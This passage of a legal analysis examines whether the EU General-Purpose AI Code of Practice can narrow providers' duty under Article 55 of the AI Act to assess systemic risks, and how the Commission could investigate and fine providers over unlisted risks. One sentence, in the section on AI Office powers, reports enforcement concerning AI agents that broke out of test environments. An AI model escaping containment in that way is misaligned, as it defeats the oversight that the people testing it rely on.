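But the literal reading would leave the first sentence with almost no effect. It has been even harder to defend since July 2026, because the Commission can no longer approve any code on general-purpose models. On that reading, "approved code" would refer to something that cannot exist. It makes more sense to read the phrase as a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

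Recital 41 supports this solution, since it ties reliance to codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites "Article 54(2)" but must mean Article 55(2), because Article 54 covers the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint. A court would probably ignore such an obvious slip.

The timing also removes most of the problem. The Commission's power to approve the Code ended six days before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so it has never been able to enforce Article 55 while it could still approve the Code.

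Even if a court took "approved" literally, signatories would lose little. They could present the same work as alternative adequate means of compliance, and the Commission would struggle to reject methods it had accepted in its own Opinion. The word also doesn't matter for a signatory that assessed only the four specified risks, because that signatory has not followed the Code.

### Could approval or common rules have changed the list of risks?

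Approving the Code would have left its list of systemic risks unchanged. The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code, which suggests accepting the text as the experts had written it, including both the four specified risks and the open search for other risks. If the Commission had wanted a fifth specified risk, someone would first have had to revise the Code.

General validity would not have made the Code compulsory either. The Act did not define the term, but Article 55(2) lets companies that do not adhere to an approved code demonstrate compliance in another way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses the same expression for codes of conduct on personal data, and companies still choose whether to join those. Meta could have stayed outside an approved Code, as it stays outside this one. The main difference would have been that opponents had a much clearer target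 for a court challenge, because an implementing act is binding.

The Commission still has a more powerful instrument, which is to adopt common rules under Article 56(9). It may do so if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if a code fails the adequacy assessment. The Code was finalised about three weeks before that deadline, and the Commission found it adequate one day before. To adopt common rules now, the Commission would first have to find the Code, or a later version, inadequate. It might do so if, for example, it concluded that signatories were consistently using the open search to dismiss serious risks.

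The rules would then replace a voluntary method with a binding one. Article 56(9) lets them cover how providers implement Articles 53 and 55, "including the issues set out in paragraph 2". Those issues include identifying the type and nature of systemic risks and setting procedures for assessing them. The Commission could therefore require every provider, whether or not it had signed the Code, to use a set method to assess discrimination or concentration of power, if the risk met the definition in Article 3(65). It could also require providers to give written reasons for each risk they excluded, which the Code does not clearly do.

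The Commission could lay down detailed tests for the four specified risks and leave the others to the general duty in Article 55. But it could not close the list by declaring that providers need not assess any other risks. That would narrow the duty the rules were supposed to implement, and an implementing act cannot amend the law it is based on.

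## Can a code narrow a duty set by an EU regulation?

A code almost certainly cannot narrow a duty set by an EU regulation, although no court has decided the point for the AI Act. A regulation outranks a voluntary code, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that an approved code of conduct cannot change the conditions set by EU data protection law. Article 55 therefore still covers risks that the Code does not list, although the Code could influence how a court reads unclear words in the Act, and the Commission's own publications can limit how it later uses its discretion.

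### The argument that lawmakers left the list to codes

A provider that wanted to assess only the four specified systemic risks would start with Article 56(2). In SpringLex's copy of the 2024 text, codes should cover "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks" (point (c)) and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing those risks (point (d)). The measures under point (d) must be proportionate and take account of severity and probability. Under Recital 116, codes help to establish a risk taxonomy, and Recital 117 calls them "a central tool for the proper compliance" with the Act.

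The provider could argue that the definition in Article 3(65) is too abstract to apply without help, as the disagreement over "specific" shows. Lawmakers could not have listed every risk of a technology that changes so quickly, so they left the list to be drawn up through a process that involved the AI Office, the member states, industry and outside experts. That process produced a list of four risks. On this view, Article 55 creates the duty and the Code specifies what it covers.

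Legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, also supports the provider's case. It requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their duties in advance, especially if a breach can lead to a fine. A company can tell that help with biological weapons is a systemic risk, but it may not be able to tell whether depression among chatbot users is one. It seems harsh to punish a company for not identifying a fifth systemic risk if the Commission has endorsed a text that names four.

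This argument is awkward under the present Code because the provider would be relying on only part of what the process produced. The same process also produced the open search for other risks. But a later version of the Code might drop that search, so the argument also needs to be considered without it.

### What Article 56 allows codes to do

Points (c) and (d) follow the word "including" in a sentence about codes that cover "at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". Identifying risks is therefore one of the subjects a code must address to cover the whole duty. It is hard to read this as a power to narrow the duty, because "at least" makes the obligations the minimum a code must cover.

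The provider could point out that the AI Office and the Board only had to "aim to ensure" this coverage, and lawmakers probably did foresee that a code might cover less. In that case, they let the Commission find the code inadequate and adopt common rules under Article 56(9). Article 56 does not reduce the obligations to match the code. If it did, every code would cover Article 55 perfectly and the adequacy assessment would be pointless.

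Point (c) also ends with "including their sources, where appropriate". "Where appropriate" may qualify only the sources or the whole point. If it qualifies the whole point, a code need not identify any types of risk, and a provider's legal duty can hardly depend on a list that a code is free to omit.

The argument also has strange results. Article 55(1) applies in the same words to all providers of models with systemic risk. If signing the Code narrowed the duty, OpenAI, which signed, would have a narrower duty than Meta, which refused, and a signatory could change its own duty by withdrawing and signing again. If the Code narrowed the duty for everyone, Meta's legal duty would shrink because of a code it refused to sign.

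### Where a code stands in the hierarchy of EU law

The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights rank highest in EU law. Legislation such as the AI Act comes next, followed by measures the Commission adopts under powers granted by that legislation. Opinions, recommendations and guidelines, often called soft law, are not binding, and neither is a voluntary code written by outside experts. A lower-ranking measure cannot amend a higher-ranking one.

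The Commission can change parts of a law only if the law grants it that power. *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law*, a case note on EU border surveillance, describes the two kinds of power in the treaty. Article 290 allows delegated acts, which can "amend or supplement certain non-essential elements" of legislation, and Article 291 allows implementing acts.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the computation threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act. The Act gives the Commission no similar power over the definition of systemic risk or the four duties in Article 55(1). Even with such a power, the Commission could change only non-essential elements of the Act, and which risks a provider must assess looks essential.

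Implementing acts allow the Commission to do less. The Court of Justice's *Parliament v Commission* (2014) concerned EURES, a European network of employment services that helps people find work in other member states. A 2011 regulation required national employment services to cooperate and allowed the Commission to adopt implementing measures. In 2012 the Commission used this power to adopt a decision on how EURES would work. The European Parliament challenged six articles of the decision, arguing that they added to the regulation. One of them admitted private companies to the network, and another promoted the mobility of young workers.

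The Court of Justice has held that when the Commission implements a law, it may provide further detail but may "neither amend nor supplement the legislative act, even as to its non-essential elements". The detail must also respect the law's essential general aims and be necessary or appropriate for implementing it.

The Court then applied the rule generously and dismissed the Parliament's action. The regulation did not reserve the cooperation to public bodies, so admitting private ones only provided further detail. The emphasis on young workers was also acceptable because it coordinated measures that member states were already taking.

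If singling out young workers counts as detail, so would singling out four risks, as long as that meant giving those risks priority. The EURES decision did not require employment services to stop helping older workers. A measure that released providers from assessing discrimination, even where it met the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), would amend Article 55 by removing part of the duty.

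The judgment is relevant to the Code only by comparison, because the Code is not a Commission act. If the Commission cannot narrow a regulation through a binding act that member states help to supervise, it can hardly do so by publishing a non-binding opinion on a text by outside experts. The Parliament and the Council could narrow Article 55, but they did not change its wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

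### The SCHUFA judgment

The closest precedent comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also provides for voluntary codes. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies credit information about individuals to clients such as banks. Two people, called UF and AB in the court papers, had gone through insolvency, and German courts released them early from their remaining debts in December 2020 and March 2021.

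Germany's public insolvency register shows such a decision for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries into its own database and kept them for three years. That period came from a code of conduct, which the association of German credit agencies had written and a data protection authority had approved.

UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete the entries, but it refused. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse found the storage lawful, so they took the case to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. In *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023), that court asked the Court of Justice whether an approved code could displace the balancing of interests that the GDPR requires.

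Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the person's own interests and rights do not override it. The Court of Justice accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing how likely a customer is to repay. But release from debt is supposed to let people return to economic life, and a bad credit record can make that very difficult. The German legislature had limited the public entry to six months, thereby deciding that the person's interests prevail after that, so SCHUFA could not justify keeping the information longer.

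The code did not change this. The Court acknowledged that codes of conduct contribute to the "proper application" of the GDPR and specify how it applies, and that an authority had approved this one. But it held that a code's conditions for lawful processing "cannot differ" from those in Article 6(1), and that a code leading to a different result "cannot be taken into account" in the balancing. SCHUFA therefore had to delete entries as soon as possible once the six months were over.

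The Court gave the code no weight in deciding whether the storage was lawful, though it did not annul the code or criticise SCHUFA for relying on it. If an AI code limited Article 55 to four risks, it would produce a different result from the Act whenever a fifth risk met the definition in Article 3(65). Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court would disregard that limit and apply the definition.

### How an AI code differs from a GDPR code

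Article 56(1) of the AI Act and Article 40(1) of the GDPR describe the purpose of codes in almost the same terms, and both use the phrase "contribute to the proper application of this Regulation".

The GDPR also weakens the provider's argument from Article 56(2)(c). The GDPR invites codes on topics including "the legitimate interests pursued by controllers in specific contexts", a controller being whoever decides how and why to process the data. SCHUFA was about that topic, and the Court still would not let a code reach a different answer from the regulation. An invitation to identify types of systemic risk should have no greater effect. Recital 98 of the GDPR lets codes "calibrate the obligations" of companies to the risk, but only "within the limits of this Regulation".

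There are real differences as well.

| | GDPR code in SCHUFA | Code under Article 56 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The association of German credit agencies | Independent experts, after wide consultation |
| Official step | Approval by a data protection authority | Non-binding Opinion from the Commission and an assessment by the Board |
| Use as proof | An element in demonstrating compliance | Providers "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance |
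| Underlying rule | A closed list of lawful grounds for using data | A general duty to assess and mitigate |
| Conflict with the law | Three years of storage instead of six months | None, if the signatory runs the open search properly |

Independent authors may make the AI Code more credible than rules an industry writes for itself, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on who wrote the code. The Court rejected the three-year period even though it had been formally approved, and the AI Code has only an Opinion, so the provider's position is weaker.

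Providers have a better argument about proof, because "may rely on" seems stronger than the GDPR's wording. The SCHUFA judgment does not discuss the GDPR's rule on codes as proof, since the dispute was about whether the storage was lawful. A court could therefore give adherence to an AI code more evidential weight without contradicting SCHUFA. Adherence would still be evidence that the provider had met the duty in Article 55(1), and would not narrow that duty.

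The most important difference is how much the underlying rules leave open. The Court of Justice described Article 6(1) as an "exhaustive and restrictive list" of the cases in which processing is lawful, and the case involved individuals' fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. Article 55(1)(b) leaves much more open, including how often to test a model and how deeply to investigate a remote risk. A code can fill such gaps without contradicting the Act. For example, it might accept a short review of existing research if a risk is very unlikely. But it could not add a condition to the definition in Article 3(65), such as requiring the risk to appear in Appendix 1.4.

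The hardest case would be a new version of the Code that expressly adopted the comparative version of the narrow reading of "specific", under which a risk counts only if the most advanced models add significantly to it. The Code would be specifying the Act if that reading is correct, but departing from it if the broad reading is correct, in which case the Court would have to disregard the Code's choice. When choosing between the readings, the Court might well find the experts' view persuasive, particularly because lawmakers asked for codes to identify types of risk. The argument from Article 56(2)(c) probably establishes at most that the Code can influence how an unclear word is interpreted, not that it can exclude risks that meet the definition on every reading.

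### Codes under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also combines a broad duty to assess systemic risks with voluntary codes, which can address particular risks under Article 45. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, describes how a code on disinformation gained official status under that article. The code began as self-regulation in 2018 and was strengthened in 2022. In October 2024 the signatories asked the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services to assess it. Both endorsed it on 13 February 2025, the Commission in an opinion and the Board in separate conclusions, with effect from 1 July 2025.

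The Commission and the AI Board used much the same form for the AI Code less than six months later. The disinformation code also remained voluntary after its endorsement, and signatories may withdraw. But very large platforms and search engines that sign it must undergo an independent annual audit of whether they keep their commitments. The AI Act requires no comparable audit of signatories.

The disinformation code contains 43 commitments, all related to one type of risk. A platform that fulfilled all of them would still have to assess other systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, such as the spread of illegal content. Under Recital 104 of that law, taking part in a code and implementing it should not in itself create a presumption of compliance.

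The comparison is limited because the disinformation code was never supposed to cover a platform's whole duty, whereas the Commission found that the AI Code covers all of Article 55. But the disinformation code does show that lawmakers can use a code to add detail on some risks while a wider duty continues to apply.

### What scholars call the Code

Hermanns calls the endorsed disinformation code a "co-regulatory instrument", and Gil Gasiola uses the same term for the procedure behind the AI Code. In co-regulation, legislation sets the duties, and companies or experts work out, under official supervision, how to meet them. Gil Gasiola describes the AI Code as a voluntary rulebook and says the binding obligations are in the Act. He also calls the four named risks "default systemic risks", a term that fits a starting list better than a complete one. Marcelin and Apraxine, writing for members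 of the European Parliament, also classify the Code as non-binding guidance.

None of these sources directly discusses whether a code could narrow Article 55. Their descriptions make it unlikely, though, because a text can help companies meet a duty only if that duty exists independently of the text.

Gil Gasiola also suggests that the Code could become a "regulatory benchmark" even if some companies never adopt it. This seems a more realistic way for the Code to narrow what providers do, and it could have a large effect without changing the law. If regulators, customers and courts got used to comparing every provider with the Code, they might treat the four named risks as all that a careful company needs to assess.

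### How non-binding texts can still have legal effects

A non-binding text does not become binding, even after decades of use. The Court of Justice's *Salvatore Grimaldi c/ Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989) concerned an Italian who had worked in Belgium between 1953 and 1980. He attributed his Dupuytren's disease, which affects the hands, to using a pneumatic drill. The Belgian fund for occupational diseases refused to recognise the disease as occupational because it was not on the national list.

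Two Commission recommendations seemed to help him. The first, from 1962, urged member states to adopt a European list of occupational diseases, which included a condition that might be comparable to his. The second, from 1966, proposed a mixed system under which workers could also get compensation for an unlisted disease if they proved that their work had caused it. Like Measure 2.1 of the Code, this mixed system combined a fixed list with a way to cover anything not on it.

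The Court of Justice held that the recommendations could not by themselves create rights that Grimaldi could enforce, even though the first was more than 25 years old. But national courts had to take them into consideration when deciding disputes, especially if the recommendations helped to interpret national measures that implemented them or were meant to supplement binding EU rules.

Judges still have a duty to consider such texts. Hubkova (2021), commenting on a Bulgarian banking case, writes that the Court referred to this duty "quite mechanically". The duty does not fix how much weight a text deserves, and a judge may still reject the text after considering it.

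Grimaldi's reasoning about recommendations probably also applies to the Commission's Opinion on the Code, because the treaty gives neither recommendations nor opinions binding force. If so, a national judge hearing a contract dispute between a provider and a business customer should consider the Opinion. The case for considering the Code itself is weaker, because an EU institution did not write it. The judge might consider both and conclude that the provider had done too little, since the Code that the Commission endorsed includes an open search.

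The Code's level of detail does not make it binding either. *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* is a case note on Belgium's challenge to a recommendation on online gambling. It reports that the General Court, the EU's lower court, considered that neither the recommendation's detailed principles nor its publication in the Official Journal affected whether it could have binding effects.

The Commission has less freedom to ignore its own publications. In the Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Commission had calculated fines for members of a district heating pipe cartel under guidelines it adopted after the infringements. The companies objected that this was retroactive and defeated their legitimate expectations.

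Those objections failed, but the Court of Justice accepted that such guidelines can have legal effects. When an institution publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them, it "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it departs from them, a court may find that it has breached general principles such as equal treatment. Later judgments let the Commission depart from its guidelines in an individual case, provided it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment.

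The part of the Commission's July 2025 Guidelines that describes how it will supervise providers probably has this effect. There, the Commission committed to focusing on whether signatories adhere to the Code. If it disregarded one signatory's adherence altogether while accepting the same work from a competitor, the signatory could complain of unequal treatment.

However, this self-imposed limit applies to choices the law leaves to the Commission, such as which companies to investigate first. Whether a risk meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is a question of law, and the Commission cannot bind itself or the Court to a wrong answer.

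### Legitimate expectations

A provider might argue that it had trusted official statements and that the Commission could not now go back on them. The principle of legitimate expectations protects such trust, under conditions that the EU courts have developed over many cases:

- The company must have received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source in the EU administration.
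- The assurances must be capable of giving a prudent company the expectation that it claims to have had.
- The assurances must comply with the law.

Under *Dansk Rørindustri*, companies also cannot expect a situation to last if the Commission has the discretion to change it, and they can expect only what they were promised. In that case, a Commission notice offered lower fines to cartel members that cooperated. They could expect the percentage reduction in the notice, but not a particular method of calculating the fine before the reduction.

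Birch, the invented signatory that assessed only the four named risks, could point to four texts.

| Text | Assurance | Help for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | None from an EU institution, and signatories accept that adherence is not conclusive | None |
| The Opinion | The Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55 | None, because Birch did not carry out the whole Code |
| The Guidelines | The Commission will focus on adherence to the Code and may count it when setting a fine | None on unlisted risks |
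| The good-faith statement | For one year, the AI Office will not reproach signatories that have not yet implemented everything | Some, for that year only |

The good-faith statement is the most precise of these. Gil Gasiola quotes the AI Office's assurance that it would "not reproach" such signatories "for violating the AI Act" and would consider them to be acting in good faith. He describes the grace period as informal, but an assurance does not need a particular form. If the Commission later objected that Birch had not searched for other risks in early 2026, Birch could cite this assurance. Birch would still have to explain what it was doing then to implement the rest of the Code, because the AI Office also offered to work with signatories towards "full compliance". A company that never intended to run the search would have a weak claim.

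Alder is in a stronger position because it ran the search and gave reasons for excluding chatbot-related depression. It can reasonably expect the Commission to accept the Code's search procedure as adequate, unless the Commission announces a change. But neither the Opinion nor the Guidelines contains any assurance that the Commission will agree with Alder's conclusion about depression, so Alder cannot expect it to.

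Even if the AI Office had told Birch in writing that the four named risks were enough, Birch could not rely on the letter for a risk that clearly meets Article 3(65). Such a direct promise would be harder to dismiss because it would be precise and come from the responsible authority, but the EU courts do not protect an expectation that contradicts an unambiguous provision of EU law.

The provision is ambiguous about a risk that qualifies only on the broad reading of "specific", so Birch could seriously argue that it was entitled to trust the regulator's interpretation. At best, that argument would protect Birch for the period before the Commission or the Court corrected the interpretation, and Birch would have to assess the risk from then on.

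Even without a promise, a provider could object to a sudden change in the accepted interpretation of the law. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court recognised that the ban on retroactive penalties may prevent an authority from applying a new interpretation that companies could not reasonably have foreseen. But the Court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their business, and to get legal advice if they need it.

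This makes the objection weak for discrimination. Recital 110 refers to discrimination, and several of the Act's negotiators publicly insisted in March 2025 that providers must assess it. The objection would be stronger for a harm that nobody had connected with these models when the provider released its model. But the provider might not need the objection then, because even a careful search could have missed the harm.

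## Could the AI Office act over a risk the Code does not name?

The AI Office could lawfully act over an unlisted risk because its powers come from the AI Act, not the Code. It can question a provider about the risk, test the model, ask for safeguards, and fine a provider that intentionally or negligently failed to assess it. But the Commission would have to establish that the risk is systemic, which few providers would dispute for the four risks the Code names. The Commission's power to order compliance with Article 55 also has a gap. The enforcement reported up to early December 2026 concerns security, AI agents that broke out of test environments, and copyright.

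### Which powers refer to codes of practice?

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to "supervise and enforce Chapter V", which contains Article 55 (SpringLex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). Later articles set out the individual powers.

| Article | Power | Role of codes in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 89(1) | Monitor compliance with the Act | Monitoring includes adherence to approved codes |
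| 89(2) | Receive complaints from companies that build on a model | None |
| 91 | Request documents and information | None |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | None |
| 93 | Request measures, up to a recall | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | The Commission takes commitments in codes into account when it sets the amount |

Article 89(1), as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page, lets the AI Office monitor compliance with the whole Act, "including" adherence to approved codes, so adherence is only one of the things it may monitor. The word "approved" raises the same puzzle as in Article 55(2), but it hardly matters here because the general monitoring power would be enough on its own.

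**Complaints** can also concern unlisted risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints that a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A recruitment firm that found that its supplier's model gave lower scores to applicants with foreign names could complain if it identified itself and gave the Commission enough information to assess the claim.

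A rejected applicant could not use this channel, because it is only for companies that have built an AI system on the model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to individuals but does not accept complaints about infringements of Articles 53 to 55. People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. They may be the most useful source of information about unlisted risks, since an employee might know which possible risks the company dropped from its list and why.

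The Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation with a qualified alert. Article 92 links these alerts to investigations of "systemic risks at Union level", not just the Code's four. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert because of its possible consequences for the provider. The panel has existed only since June 2026, when the Commission appointed its members for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

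**Information requests** are the easiest power to use. Article 91(1), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance "with this Regulation". It could therefore ask a signatory for the full list of candidate risks from its open search and its reasons for rejecting discrimination as a systemic risk. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and mention the possible fines.

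It is less clear that Article 91 lets the Commission demand a new study. A provider that had never considered discrimination could truthfully answer that it had no assessment of that risk. That answer would satisfy the request, but it would also give the Commission good evidence for a case under Article 55.

**Evaluations** let the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation, and the Office must consult the AI Board before using either. The Office may check a provider's compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel, so an alert is not required.

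A provider might object to the second ground by arguing that the risk is not systemic, so there is nothing to investigate. Accepting this objection would make the power nearly useless, because the Office often needs the evaluation to find out whether a risk is systemic. The first ground avoids the problem because it concerns only whether the provider has complied with the Act.

The Commission can request access to a model through an API, the interface other software uses to send it requests, and can ask for source code. Such access would work well for detecting discrimination, because testers could submit thousands of job applications that differed only in the applicants' names. It would work less well for detecting depression among chatbot users, which develops over months. The Office would also need the provider's data on how people use the model, which it could request under Article 91.

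### The gap in the power to order compliance

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request providers to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) introduce mitigation measures, if the AI Office has evaluated the model under Article 92 and the results raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
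- (c) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Although the Act calls these requests, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one risks a fine.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55. The Commission can use point (a) to make a provider publish a missing summary of its training data, which is an Article 53 duty, but not to make the provider do a missing assessment of discrimination. This is strange, because Article 55 sets the extra duties for the most dangerous models.

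Lawmakers may have intended the gap. They wrote a separate power for systemic risks in point (b), with a higher threshold, perhaps because safeguards against these risks can require expensive changes to a model. They may also have overlooked the gap. The text quoted above is the version of 27 July 2026, so that month's amendments did not close it. A court would probably hesitate to read point (a) as covering Article 55, particularly since ignoring a request can lead to a fine.

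For an unlisted risk, the Commission therefore has to use point (b) and evaluate the model first, doing much of the assessment that the provider skipped. Even then, it can request only "mitigation measures" under point (b). The Commission could probably ask a provider to limit very long conversations with distressed users and to measure whether the limit helped, because the measurement would be part of the safeguard. A request only to assess the risk of depression would be harder to fit into that wording.

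Point (b) is especially useful to the Commission because it does not require an infringement. Even if a provider has followed the Code carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion, the Commission can request mitigation if the AI Office's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission does not need proof that the harm has occurred.

Point (c) does not expressly require an evaluation, so read literally, it would let the Commission request a recall over an unlisted risk without testing the model. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was "necessary and appropriate" if nobody had measured the risk. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as options for extreme cases.

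A dispute might also end in a settlement. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A provider might rather add safeguards for vulnerable users than spend years arguing about whether depression is a systemic risk. Those users would benefit, but the settlement would leave the meaning of "specific" in Article 3(65) undecided.

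The Commission can fine a provider for a missing assessment, even though point (a) does not let it order one. Article 101 applies to infringements of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation" and does not exclude Article 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page supports including Article 55, because the recital says the obligations on providers of general-purpose models should be enforceable "by means of fines", among other things. The prospect of a second fine would have much the same effect as an order.

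### What the Commission must prove to impose a fine

Under Article 101(1), on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringed the Act. For an omitted risk, it would have to establish that:

1. the company is the provider of a model to which Article 55 applies;
2. the risk meets the definition in Article 3(65);
3. the provider did less to assess or mitigate the risk than Article 55(1)(b) requires;
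4. the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

A breach of the Code is not on this list. If a signatory failed to run the open search in Measure 2.1, the Commission could not fine it for that alone. It would have to show that the failure also infringed Article 55, though the breach would be useful evidence.

The second step makes the duty to assess unlisted risks harder to enforce. A signatory that had tested its model poorly for biological weapons risk could hardly deny that this risk is systemic, because it had promised to treat it as such. If the signatory had instead ignored the risk of depression, the Commission would first have to prove that the harm was specific to high-impact capabilities, using a definition that no court has interpreted.

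The Commission could try to avoid most of this argument by relying on the word "possible" in Article 55(1)(b). On this theory, a provider infringes the Act if it never looks at a plausible risk, even if that risk turns out not to be systemic. The Commission would need to show that depression was a plausible systemic risk, which is much easier than proving that it meets every part of the definition.

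The provider would reply that Article 55 requires it to assess risks, not to search for them. It could add that, if depression is not a systemic risk, it has assessed every risk the Act covers. I think the Commission's argument is stronger, because a duty to assess possible risks makes little sense if a provider can decide there are none without looking. But the fine for not investigating a risk that proved unimportant would probably be small.

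Article 101 also allows the Commission to fine a provider for some failures without proving that a risk is systemic. These include not complying with an information request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. A company that refused to explain how it had treated discrimination could therefore be fined even if discrimination turned out not to be a systemic risk.

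Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. If the Commission does impose a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Two providers that omit the same risk

Birch, the invented signatory from earlier, assessed only the four risks the Code names. Elm, another invented company, refused to sign the Code. It tested its model thoroughly for cyberattacks and biological weapons but, like Birch, never considered depression among chatbot users.

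Suppose new research shows that heavy use of both companies' chatbots worsens depression, and that the newest models worsen it considerably more than older ones because users become more attached to them. Suppose also that the harm is large enough to meet the other conditions in Article 3(65). The risk is then systemic even under the comparative version of the narrow reading, so both companies should have assessed it.

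A company that runs a wellbeing app on both models complains to the Commission. The AI Office asks Birch and Elm how they identified systemic risks. The Office already has Birch's Model Report, which should describe the open search but does not. Elm sends its own risk policy, which does not mention mental health. If neither has done any other work on that risk, both have infringed Article 55(1)(b), and the Code does not change that.

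The Code does affect how easily the Commission can prove negligence. Birch had promised to search for other risks, drawing on examples that included public mental health, so its omission of that risk is hard to call an unavoidable mistake. Elm had made no such promise, but the Code was public, and the Commission expects providers that have not signed it to explain why their own methods suffice. A careful company in Elm's position would at least have compared its list of risks with the Code's.

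Signing therefore leaves Birch slightly worse off than Elm on negligence, even though Elm did no more than Birch and promised less. This is less unfair than it may seem, because Birch also had the advantages of signing, including an official promise to concentrate on its adherence to the Code. It would be stranger if breaking its own commitment left Birch better off than a company that never made one.

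For signatories and non-signatories alike, Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Birch | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €40 billion | €300 million |
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €9 million |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 billion | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies and can be a larger share of a company's turnover. Elm's maximum fine is 5% of its turnover, compared with 3% for Birch. The ceiling for providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 is not the 7% of turnover that some press reports on the Act mention.

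These are maximum fines, and the actual fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. If Birch ignored the research for two years while its own staff warned of suicides, it could expect a much larger fine than if it corrected the omission within a month of the first study.

Alder ran the open search and gave reasons for excluding depression. Suppose it compared its model with older ones and found no difference, but its study was too short to show the effect. Alder may still have infringed Article 55, since the risk was systemic. But if the study followed good scientific practice at the time, the Commission would struggle to show that Alder was negligent.

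For Alder, a request for mitigation under Article 93(1)(b) would make more sense than a fine. The AI Office could evaluate the model, show Alder the new evidence and ask for safeguards. If Alder refused, the Commission could fine it for not complying with the request, and Alder's earlier care would no longer be much of a defence.

The protection also depends on how Alder reached its decision. An entry that reads only "depression: not specific to high-impact capabilities" would show that someone had considered the risk, but not that the decision was reasonable. If Alder had rejected each unlisted risk in a single sentence, the Commission could fairly conclude that Alder had followed Measure 2.1 in form only.

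### Which defences might work?

Birch would probably argue first that it was entitled to rely on the Commission's endorsement of the Code. This defence is likely to fail, because a legitimate expectation requires a precise assurance and nobody had promised that the four named risks were enough. It might succeed for the grace period that ended in August 2026.

An argument that the company was not negligent is more likely to succeed, at least for some risks. Article 101 requires intention or negligence but does not set out how to judge a company that misunderstood the law. *Dansk Rørindustri*, the pipe cartel case, holds professionals to a high standard of care, so Birch could not easily claim to have misunderstood Measure 2.1.

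But a company might have omitted discrimination because it read "specific" narrowly. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter read it in much the same way, and the Commission's Guidelines tend to support that reading. If the Court later adopted the broad reading, it would be harsh to call the company careless for agreeing with them. I suspect a documented and reasonable interpretation would at least reduce a fine, and might prevent one. It would not help a company that thought of the argument only after the Commission had written to it.

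The Commission can make this defence much weaker by announcing its position in advance. For example, a published warning that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk would put every provider on notice, whether or not it had signed the Code. A provider could still challenge the Commission's interpretation in court, but it could no longer claim to have been unaware of the issue.

Proportionality is mainly an argument about the amount of the fine. A provider that omitted a remote risk for a few months, caused no harm and corrected the mistake should pay far less than one that concealed evidence of widespread harm. For a company such as Elm, a fine close to €15 million might also be disproportionate to the infringement, even though it is within the ceiling. But Article 101(3) also requires fines to be "dissuasive", and a fine of €100,000 would probably not deter a company with Birch's turnover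 from saving money on risk assessment.

As a last defence, a provider could point to its commitments under the Code. Article 101(1) requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine. The article does not require the Commission to reduce the fine because of them, but in its Guidelines the Commission presents adherence as a possible reason for leniency. Alder could expect some credit for carrying out the search. Birch could ask for credit for its work on the four named risks, but the Commission could reply that this work was unrelated to the infringement and that Birch had broken the relevant commitment.

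### Enforcement since August 2026

A procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it opens and closes proceedings that may lead to a fine. It also gives providers rights such as access to the file. EUR-Lex's description of its scope refers to evaluations under Article 92 and fines under Article 101, and does not limit them to the risks named in the Code.

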